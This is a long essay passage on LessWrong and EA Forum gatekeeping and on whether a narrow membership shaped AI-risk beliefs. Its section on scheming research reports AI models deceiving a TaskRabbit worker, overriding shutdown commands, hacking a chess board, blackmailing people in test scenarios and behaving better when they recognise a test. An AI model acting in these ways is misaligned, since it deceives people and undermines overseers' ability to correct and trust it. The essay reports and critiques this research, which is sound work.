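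LessWrong tries to separate a comment's quality from whether readers agree with it. Comments have a second score, on which readers can record disagreement without affecting karma, the main score. At least one user suspected that the two scores still influence each other, because readers who see that a comment has a poor agreement score also downvote it. Posts have had only the main score.

The EA Forum runs on the same software, and its members have argued about vote weights for years. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user said that giving insiders so much more power obviously encouraged groupthink. Another defended the design as a "walled garden" with walls low enough to climb. In April 2025 the forum polled its members in *Vote power should scale with karma*. At the time, a new user's strong vote was worth 2 points and a veteran's was worth 8. One respondent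 wanted a smaller gap because two heavy downvotes could sink a reasonable comment on animal welfare. Another said that weighted votes helped make moderation sustainable.

The designer of LessWrong's rate limits doubted that voters punish dissent, and thought that people who complain of it have usually written something weak or repeated an old argument. In the designer's experience, high-quality contrarian posts do very well. For a long time, the most upvoted post on the site was a critique of Yudkowsky's institute by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

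The same moderator also thought that low-quality posts tend to gain some votes if they agree with the consensus and lose some if they don't. If so, dissenters have to write better than people who agree to get the same score, and a newcomer is less likely than Karnofsky to do that on the first attempt. This is an experienced moderator's impression from daily work, and nobody has tested it by counting votes.

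### Getting into the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is the most selective of the forums. Doing excellent professional work on alignment is not enough to join. According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, people are usually offered membership only after several existing members are excited about their writing. The administrators think of members as curators because members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum.

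Everyone else can post on LessWrong and hope the post is promoted to the AI Alignment Forum, or submit to the forum directly. According to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, administrators decide on a submission within three days and explain any refusal in at least one sentence. In the meantime, the piece appears on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it.

During the forum's trial period, the administrators asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see different kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical alignment research scored 4.4 and new machine learning research 4.2. Informal discussion of "very core background questions" about advanced AI scored 3.3, and ordinary forecasting of when AI will match people scored 2.2. An outsider's doubts are likely to concern those background questions, which these specialists wanted to see less often than new research. However, the sample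 was small, and the membership has changed since.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), an interpretability researcher complained of a long and opaque admissions process that ended in refusal. The researcher had applied three times and could get an answer only through a personal contact. A review of 70 papers that the researcher co-wrote had appeared on the forum, but the researcher couldn't reply to comments on it there.

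In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an administrator apologised and explained that the inability to reply was a bug and that the application form actually collected information for future rounds of invitations. But the administrator defended the closed membership, saying that almost every researcher the team consulted when setting up the forum had said they would not take part in an open one. The administrator added that most academic discussion is also closed, and that much less of it is visible to the public.

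The researcher answered that anyone may submit a paper to a conference and, if it is accepted, attend and argue for it. The researcher had also found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum. Both were right, because the forum is unusually open to readers but also unusually restrictive about who can post. By August 2021 non-members could submit work directly, which partly addressed the complaint.

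The Alignment Forum's criteria for admitting members stayed vague. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, a moderator was asked what sort of comments would qualify and said the details were "harder to articulate". A newly admitted member then asked why they had been let in. People who know the judges can meet unwritten standards more easily, since they can ask about them or copy what works.

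### Two disputes about outsiders

In 2023 a professional forecaster of financial prices posted a long critique of the AI doom argument on LessWrong. The forecaster accepted that AI would probably become much smarter than people and that intelligence doesn't make anything kind. The forecaster's main doubt was about what intelligence can achieve. If the cure for cancer were the venom of a rare toad, and nobody had analysed it, a superintelligence that had read all the published research would still need time to find the toad and run trials. The forecaster also thought that nobody should be more than 90% sure how such a complicated system will behave.

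The forecaster's second complaint was about language. Finance uses jargon to keep clever laymen out, the forecaster said, and AI risk was "many times worse". The forecaster also found the standard explanations far too long and thought Yudkowsky's best-known list of reasons for pessimism read like a rant. Another objection was that Yudkowsky, who had written millions of words on the subject, had brushed off a detailed critique by Quintin Pope as "kinda long".

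The replies were mostly friendly. A maker of educational videos about AI safety answered that a true claim does not always have a short, convincing explanation, and that anyone who understood a full explanation would no longer be a layman. Someone else pointed out that the critique, at 2,398 words, was longer than one of the articles it called horrifically long. A commenter who put the chance of doom at 70% replied to the toad argument that an AI could take over by ordinary persuasion, hacking and warfare, without miraculous inventions. This commenter also thought that anyone with an estimate below 20% was being very unreasonable.

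Then a third person remarked that 70% and 20% are quite close in log-odds, a scale that measures how much evidence it would take to move someone from one belief to another. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the first odds are about nine times the second. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by eleven, so 20% and 70% are slightly closer together on this scale than 90% and 99%. The third person's point was that two people this close could both be reasonable.

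The forecaster said this violated common sense, because 20% and 70% have very different implications for what to do about a risk. This is also right, since a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care far more about the gap between 20% and 70% than the gap between 90% and 99%. The two sides were answering different questions, and the technical term made this harder to notice. The outsider still got a proper hearing, including an offer of a video call.

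Forrest Landry argues that no one can build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) that stays safe and beneficial in the long run, and that people can know this with complete certainty, as they know that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. One of Landry's supporters wrote on the EA Forum that Paul Christiano had lightly read an overview of the work and judged it "crankery", and that this protected other insiders from having to consider it.

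The supporter blamed the lack of a shared vocabulary and a long list of biases. One was belief bias, the habit of judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion seems plausible. Landry explained that "100%" meant that the argument was finite and every step was shown, so someone could in principle turn it into a computer program and run it. Readers who hadn't seen that explanation probably took "100%" as overconfidence.

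Another forum member replied that the list of biases did not show whether the work was any good. The community's biases might explain why people ignored a great advance, but the supporters' own biases would explain their confidence in worthless work equally well. The member advised presenting the argument itself. Experts must set some standard for which strangers' work to read, and they miss good ideas if it is too high and waste time on bad ones if it is too low. Asking readers to study at length before they could see the work's value made matters worse. The supporter agreed to set out the argument gradually.

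The supporter was right that a quick reader can misjudge unfamiliar terms. But Christiano was reportedly reacting to an extraordinary claim, and whoever makes such a claim is responsible for making it intelligible. Even a program that checked every step of Landry's argument would not show whether the definitions describe real AI systems.

### Do these cases amount to epistemic injustice?

In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways of wronging people as knowers. *Testimonial injustice* happens when a listener believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice about who the speaker is. The standard example is a police officer who doubts a witness for being Black. *Hermeneutical injustice* happens when a group lacks shared concepts for its own experience because it has had little say in which concepts society develops. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a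 woman whose boss kept touching her could find it hard to explain what was wrong, even to herself.

Neither dispute is a clear case of testimonial injustice. People answered the finance forecaster's arguments at length. Landry's supporter complained of prejudice against outsiders, but Fricker's central cases involve social identities such as race, sex and class, and there is no sign that any of these affected Christiano's judgement. A fast, dismissive reading may be mistaken without being prejudiced. The case of the woman of colour in Agarwalla's survey, whose manager treated her criticisms as oversensitivity, fits the concept much better.

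Weighted voting can have an unequal effect without any prejudice. LessWrong's software weights votes only by the voter's karma. But most of the site's users are men, so men probably cast most of the heaviest votes, and their sense of what is interesting has more influence on what everyone reads. This effect may be a reason to change the weights, but it does not fit Fricker's concept.

Hermeneutical injustice fits the jargon problem even less well. A newcomer who has never heard of instrumental convergence lacks one of the forum's concepts, but doesn't need it to understand their own life. A more serious possibility is that forum members don't know the many concepts scholars of discrimination have for what automated decisions do to people. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus used the term "wilful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases in which powerful people refuse to learn concepts that others have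 developed. Researchers in the two fields rarely write papers together, which is evidence that they have little contact but doesn't show that forum members refuse to learn these concepts.

### Shallow and deep criticism

In early 2023, after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, about ten effective altruists anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of the movement. In the section *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, the group argued that effective altruists welcome shallow criticism but resist deep criticism. Shallow criticism proposes an adjustment in the movement's own language, such as rating a charity programme 12% higher. Deep criticism suggests that something fundamental is wrong, faults powerful people, or comes from a different political outlook.

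Their best example was an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The entry warned against relying on money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its writer used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and it won nothing. A related comment that gave reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried drew so many downvotes that its author deleted it. The group also cited the trouble Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had publishing a critical paper. The group's proposed remedies included equal voting weight for every user and funding for hostile research.

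Readers raised several objections:

- One said the group had assumed that effective altruists ignored anti-capitalist and postcolonial critiques out of closed-mindedness, when they might have read them and found them bad.
- Another noticed that the recommended critics were nearly all on the left, and doubted that the group wanted the movement to learn from its right-wing critics too.
- A third compared accepting a deep critique to the Catholic Church accepting that Jesus was not divine. An organisation that agreed would have little reason to go on existing.
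- In *EAs should read more deep critiques of EA, especially external ones*, a sceptic doubted that newer members could tell deep criticism from criticism that was speculative and wrong.

Scott Alexander had argued earlier that specific criticisms often hurt more than sweeping ones because they require someone to act. An organisation can applaud an attack on its whole worldview and carry on as before, but it is harder to applaud the criticism that a particular grant was a mistake. If Alexander is right, the group was wrong about which kind of criticism is harder to accept.

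Ansgar and a co-author, Emil, defended the group in a reply to the blogger Ozy. They said that critics most need support while they are still drafting and unsure of themselves, and that Cremer and Kemp seemed to have received little until they went public. This distinction is useful because votes on published posts don't measure criticism that people gave up on.

The contest entry was right about Bankman-Fried, and its failure to win embarrassed the movement, but one case can't establish that depth itself counts against a critic. That would require comparing how readers treated deep and shallow criticisms of similar quality, and neither the group nor its opponents had such a comparison. A pseudonymous critic who considered their own post deep said that spreading power more widely would not have made them use their real name.

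### What analyses of forum text have found

As part of the project that ranked EA Forum authors, Alejandro Botas, who worked with Brooks, had language models score every fourth post since the start of 2024 from 1 to 10 on qualities such as reasoning, evidence and precision. Posts with more karma tended to score higher, and scores from more capable models matched karma more closely. Botas took this as a sign that the scores track real quality to some extent, which would imply that karma does too.

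The test is partly circular. Botas did not have human experts grade the same posts, so karma was the only check on the model. If a house style raises both karma and the model's scores, the two will match regardless of quality. One of the scores, "cooperativeness", included how far a post was "epistemically aligned with the reader", so a post that shares its readers' assumptions would do well on that part by definition. The model also gave higher quality scores to posts whose authors it estimated to be more famous, perhaps because good writers become well known, or because the model, like the voters, is biased towards familiar names.

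The project also produced a passage about the "high barrier to entry" that abstract language creates, which critics of the forum might want to quote. The passage isn't based on any measurement. A language model wrote it, along with a poem, when given about a million tokens (words or parts of words) of forum text and instructed to describe the forum's collective spirit.

An experiment would show more clearly whether writing style affects how seriously forum users take an argument. Researchers could write the same argument in forum language and in plain words, then have a random half of a group of regular users rate each version without knowing the author. If the plain version scored lower, style would be the reason. To test for bias against dissent, researchers could keep the style the same and change the conclusion.

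### The case for the barriers

Defenders of the forums have good reasons for most of these rules. A few volunteers and a small staff cannot give detailed feedback to everyone, and AI has made it very easy to produce a long essay that looks thoughtful. Researchers will leave a site where they have to search for anything worth reading. The moderators' count of nine rejected comments for every two or three good ones is rough and reflects their own judgement, but it suggests that most of what people posted on an unfiltered forum would be poor.

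Jargon can also make discussion more precise, but people often use it loosely, and then it still shuts out newcomers without giving insiders the precision. One effective altruist collected examples of members of the movement writing "existential risk" when they meant only extinction, although the term also covers permanent tyranny. Others used "unilateralist's curse" for any danger that grows with the number of people able to cause harm. The term properly refers to cases where well-meaning people each decide alone whether to act, so the most optimistic of them goes ahead when the group as a whole would have held back.

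Jargon can also help outsiders. One reader of that collection observed that jargon marks people as members, which may be useful to someone whom others don't immediately take for one. A woman at a meeting full of men could use it to show in a sentence that she has read the same books. But she would have to read them first, and the men might not face the same test.

Specialists in every field expect newcomers to learn its terms, and even most AI researchers don't know the theoretical terms used on the forums. But a biologist can refer a creationist to a textbook whose basics nearly all biologists accept, while alignment researchers have no such book. One LessWrong user, urging colleagues to write more clearly, pointed out that they disagree even about which approaches make sense, so they can't assume that a reader shares their premises. A reading list built around one author's blog posts is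 therefore a doubtful test of competence, though it still shows whether a newcomer has made an effort.

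## Which assumptions are blamed on a narrow membership, and is the blame deserved?

Critics of the forums often attribute beliefs they reject to the kind of people who hold them. They have done this with the beliefs that intelligent agents maximise a goal, that extinction outweighs other harms, that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, that alignment is a technical problem, and that odd behaviour in a language model is a sign of scheming.

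### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Rejecting a belief because of its origin is a mistake philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed many of the basic methods of statistics, including correlation, and all three were committed eugenicists. Correlation still works, and researchers who study racial bias in software routinely use it.

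A belief's origin can still affect how much weight other people should give it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but its reading is no evidence of the room's temperature. Similarly, if forum members would have come to expect an AI takeover whatever the evidence, because their friends expect one and funders pay people to study it, then the number of members who expect a takeover is no evidence that one will happen. A takeover might still be coming, but an outsider would have to examine the arguments to judge that.

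A critic who blames a belief on the narrow membership should show that the membership produced the belief and would have done so even if the belief were false. Most critics try to show only that the membership produced it.

### Agents that maximise a goal

Forum writers have often treated an intelligent agent as something that maximises a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. For Bostrom's paperclip machine, the number is how many paperclips exist. Aligning such an agent would mean finding a function that captures what people value.

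Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, challenged this picture in a 2020 talk at an effective altruism conference for Asia and the Pacific. Tan said that alignment researchers lived in a philosophical bubble. In Tan's account, they preferred neural networks to systems that reason with explicit symbols, and they modelled people as reward-seeking learners, moved more by desires than by reasons or commitments. They also equated rationality with maximising expected value and judged actions by their outcomes. Tan attributed the first two assumptions largely to the recent success of deep learning, and the other two to economics, computer science and effective altruism.

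Tan offered alternatives from Chinese and Buddhist philosophy. On one reading of Confucius, people could not express respect at all without ritual and etiquette, so they learn much of what they value from shared norms. On this view, an AI that recorded each person's preferences and then balanced them against each other would get the order wrong, because shared norms help form those preferences. MIRI asked in 2011 what should happen to an AI's goal when the AI revises the concepts that define it. Madhyamaka Buddhism, which holds that no description of the world is uniquely correct, might help with this problem.

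Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, replied that the mathematics allows a function to score whole histories as well as final results. It can therefore rank a history with a broken promise below one without a broken promise, even if everyone ends up equally well off. Tan accepted this but still thought reward was a poor framework for thinking about values.

Shah also thought researchers could avoid defining the good. They need a way to build AI that carries out a task as people meant it, and society can use markets, regulation and public pressure to decide which tasks to give it. Children learn common sense without any theory of ethics. Tan answered that common sense includes moral and social sense, so teaching it to a machine might be about as hard as defining the good. Another commenter doubted that any existing philosophy, Western or Buddhist, contained solutions to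 such specific technical problems, but was keener on involving living students of those traditions.

By Tan's own account, a few academic disciplines deserve most of the blame. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s, and a far more mixed group of economists and computer scientists would probably have brought the same theory to the discussion. The forums may have made people too confident in it. Transformer lists the claim that AIs will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims LessWrong has endorsed in the past. But the fear of AI takeover doesn't depend on AIs maximising expected utility perfectly, since people with inconsistent preferences have seized power many times.

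### Extinction above other harms

*Democratising Risk* (2021), the paper that Cremer and Kemp had trouble publishing, challenged a moral assumption. Both worked inside the field, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In a later version, published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe a "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming something more than human, and total utilitarianism, which says that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, however many people share it.

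Together these views can make extinction outweigh almost everything else. One low estimate in the chapter is that 10<sup>16</sup> people (ten million billion) could still live on Earth. An action that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, which is more than the number of people alive today and so more than any malaria programme could save. Estimates that include simulated minds in space go as high as 10<sup>58</sup>.

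Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. So if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

As evidence that few people share this outlook, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, and a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists. They accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they worry that a small group will choose which dangers everyone else must live with. For example, Bostrom has argued that preventing some catastrophes could require surveillance of everyone, and people with other values may consider that worse than the risk.

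In the EA Forum post announcing *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and that its authors had lost friends and collaborators over it. Senior scholars had told them privately that people could lose their funding for criticising central figures. In the comments, William MacAskill offered to help fund similar criticism, and representatives of Open Philanthropy and EA Funds also welcomed critiques. These replies were reassuring, although a funder that did punish critics would be unlikely to say so publicly.

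Many readers thought the paper covered too much and asserted more than it argued. One objected that it tolerated a future without industry, in which the reader thought nearly half of all children would die. Another, who recommended grants, doubted that such extreme premises were necessary. If Earth keeps a population of eight billion ordinary people for the next 100,000 years, and each lives for 80 years, about ten trillion people will be born in that time. Even if each of them matters only 1% as much as someone alive now, together they would count as much as 100 billion living people, about twelve times the present population.

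This calculation doesn't depend on transhumanism, but it does give weight to people who may never exist, and some philosophers think they should have no weight. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, but not because it would prevent future births. Someone with that view could still be very worried about AI, because a 1% chance of killing everyone alive means 80 million deaths on average.

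A narrow membership therefore deserves more blame for the ranking of extinction above all other harms than for the fear of extinction. Narrowness also matters more for this ranking than for a factual belief, because experiments can correct a factual mistake that a whole group shares but can't show how much a future person matters. So a narrow group has more reason to ask what other people think about the ranking.

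Cremer and Kemp also blamed the techno-utopian approach for treating technology as unstoppable, and criticized Ord's *The Precipice* for recommending research on safe advanced AI over delaying its development. Prominent people in the field have since taken the opposite position. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for AI development to be shut down.

### Intelligence as a single scale

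Bostrom and Yudkowsky have each drawn intelligence as a line. A mouse is near one end, followed by a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" and Einstein very close together, and the line continues far beyond them. The picture suggests that an AI will pass from ordinary human ability to genius almost at once and then keep going.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence to eugenics. They made the argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces it on its website in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements whose members hope technology will transform humanity. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General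 Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics.

Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements inherited a habit of ranking people by intelligence, along with racist and ableist attitudes, and that these now shape the companies building AI. They also argue that testers can check whether a system built for a defined task is safe, but that nobody has defined artificial general intelligence well enough to test it.

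In 2023, James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared an early version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and said that it ignored the long tradition of transhumanism on the left. The acronym also groups together people who want to build superintelligence quickly, people who want to ban it, and donors who buy malaria nets.

The history of the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale does little to show that the idea is wrong, just as Francis Galton's support for eugenics does not discredit correlation, which he helped develop. The idea isn't unique to the forums either. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists still measure a general factor of intelligence. But the forums' membership may make the idea feel natural. LessWrong's census asks for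 IQ scores, which few hobby groups do.

The danger argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. An AI that can't cook could still be dangerous if it were much better than people at hacking, persuasion and designing weapons. Forecasts depend more on such a scale, because a date for "human-level AI" means little if a system passes people in mathematics years before it can do a plumber's job. Links between transhumanists and eugenicists also have no bearing on whether the engineering argument is sound.

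### Alignment as a technical problem

Bostrom told the *New York Times* that alignment is "a technical problem". *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a critical essay by Dai, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley, connects this view to Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of *intent alignment*, which counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what a person wants. This definition makes the problem easier for engineers because it leaves out whether the person wants something good and what to do when people disagree.

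Dai describes the method behind the early versions of ChatGPT. People compared pairs of answers and chose the one that was more helpful, honest and harmless. The developers trained a second model to predict those choices and used its predictions to improve the chatbot. Anthropic used a similar method for Claude, with an AI making the comparisons. Dai points out that this approach can find a universal standard of good behaviour only if one exists.

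It can also teach a chatbot to sound good without changing the underlying model much. Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both described a shy, diligent girl called Mei who resented her parents' high expectations.

Dai mostly blames money for this, and notes that many people worried about extinction make similar complaints about AI companies. Companies have a commercial reason to make their chatbots polite and useful, whether or not their staff read LessWrong. Tech Policy Press, drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, puts more weight on the community's culture. It also emphasizes a failure to ask whose safety is at stake. At the time of Britain's 2023 AI summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with deepfakes.

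Shah's answer to Tan applies here too. A town that wants a bridge needs people working on both the technical question of whether it will stand up and the political question of where to build it. Many people in AI safety do work on laws and institutions. But the two kinds of question are harder to separate for chatbots, because the engineers who train a model to be "harmless" are also choosing what counts as harm.

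Dai also argues that every takeover scenario depends on people first giving AI control of important decisions, money or infrastructure. If so, limiting what AI may control could help as much as training it better. A safety researcher could reply that a capable enough system could break into computers it had not been given access to, or that companies under pressure from competitors will hand over control anyway, though the second reply accepts that much of the problem is political.

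A field full of computer scientists is likely to see technical problems, so the membership probably deserves some of the blame. But commercial pressure would have pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to judge how much of the blame the membership deserves.

### Odd behaviour as scheming

An AI system *schemes* if it secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who wrote it, all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

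Early research on ape language seemed promising. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But the researchers, some of whom raised the animals like children, recorded the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild apes. When he documented every session and studied the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a 16-sign string of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

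Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming researchers also rely on anecdotes, leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory and overstate their findings. They give several examples:

- GPT-4 famously hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out, and claimed to be blind. Accounts of this often omit that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing.
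- In a study of whether models hide their abilities, the researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This could simply show that models follow instructions.
- In another experiment, a model under orders to complete its task sometimes overrode a command to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that has orders to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that frightening.

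They accept some results. For example, they agree that OpenAI's o3 was hacking when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program.

They also blame the researchers' social circle. They say that people who are worried about AI may read too much into a strange result, and that most of these papers come from overlapping groups of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects superintelligence soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies had passed peer review. They say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

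The critics' case has a gap because they chose examples of each fault without counting how many papers had it. Artificial scenarios can also be informative. Engineers learn how a car fails by driving it into a wall, even if few drivers will hit one at that angle. If a model with access to a company's email blackmails someone, the harm to the victim is the same even if the model was only playing a role.

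Later work has met some of the criticisms. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported how often models covertly broke rules in 26 evaluations, before and after training meant to prevent it. For o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models also broke rules less often when they recognised that they were being tested, so the lower figure may understate how often o3 would do so outside tests. The study had the measurements and comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues wanted, but its authors came from the same small field.

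The history of ape research suggests that narrow membership was only part of the problem. Terrace was as hopeful as anyone when he started, and he found the mistake because he kept better records. Still, few computer scientists would have thought of Nim, and it took people who knew the history of psychology, such as the cognitive neuroscientist Summerfield, to notice the resemblance.

### Did outsiders reach the same conclusions?

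Some people with no stake in the forums' culture also fear an AI takeover, which suggests that the culture isn't the only source of that fear. The best-known examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did foundational work on neural networks and didn't need the forums or effective altruist money for their careers. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI. Later that month, he and Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

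Hinton and Bengio had already heard the argument from others. The *New Yorker* described Hinton discussing the subject with Bostrom at a meeting in 2015, when Hinton still thought such machines were decades away. That same year, Bengio signed an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both became much more worried after seeing what the language models of 2022 and 2023 could do. Their agreement is stronger evidence than that of another LessWrong regular, but weaker than it would be if they had never heard the argument.

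Norbert Wiener gave his warning in 1960, almost fifty years before LessWrong began, so the idea clearly can arise without a rationalist community. But Wiener, Hinton and Bengio are all men who worked in mathematics or computing, so their agreement can't show whether people from other backgrounds would have found the argument as convincing. Men with this background don't all agree either, since Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear of takeover is misplaced.

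Hinton and Bengio mostly warn about losing control of machines smarter than people. Their warnings support the forums' main fear, but not the view that the needs of trillions of future people should outweigh the needs of people alive now.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from the harms AI is already doing, which could be true even if the forums are right about the risk. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, notes that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects on behalf of poorer countries that wealthy people in the global North worry about future suffering while ignoring suffering that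 already exists.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment by creating hype. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New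 York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated different risks.

The existential items made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same items affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
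|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

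A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the items had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by luck.

Only one of the seven changes went in the direction critics predicted, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It also did not reappear in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study's result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least from reading a few headlines.

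The result surprised few people on the forums. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, noted that Hoes had mocked existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. Any bias Hoes had ran against the finding, which makes the finding easier to trust.

But people can rate two dangers nine out of ten without choosing between them, while a minister with limited time has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions in a single sitting, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the study counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

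The evidence on institutions is weaker. In late 2023 an AI governance researcher, who admitted to being closer to the existential risk camp, compared Google searches for extinction risk with searches for 14 topics, people and organisations in AI ethics. The researcher found no clear effect on ten of them. Interest in extinction risk seemed to raise interest in two of the others and lower it in the remaining two, one of which was copyright. The model assumed that no hidden cause linked the topics, which is unlikely in a year when AI was so widely in the news.

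Funders also continued to support AI ethics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Gebru's institute, and that November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Silva and Oduro found that ethics papers also held a steady share of conference programmes while safety papers multiplied. None of this shows how much attention or money ethics would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

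Britain's summit in November 2023 fits the critics' argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with present harms. But relying on national governments does little for people in countries whose governments have no real power over foreign AI companies.

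## Do people outside these communities judge AI risk differently?

Many people outside the forums worry about AI, but few consider extinction their main concern. AI researchers are mostly hopeful about the technology, and the typical researcher thinks a catastrophe is far less likely than leading figures in AI safety do. The public is more pessimistic than researchers about AI in general. Whether it also fears disaster more than they do depends on how pollsters ask the question.

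### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It has run four, most recently in 2024, according to its *FAQ*, but the newest published results date from autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. On one question, the median answer was a 5% probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

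In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for much the same outcome before 2100. That figure covers only attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, and the two surveys were two eventful years apart. But the estimates differ fivefold, so the two groups probably do disagree.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as able to see the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of those invited.

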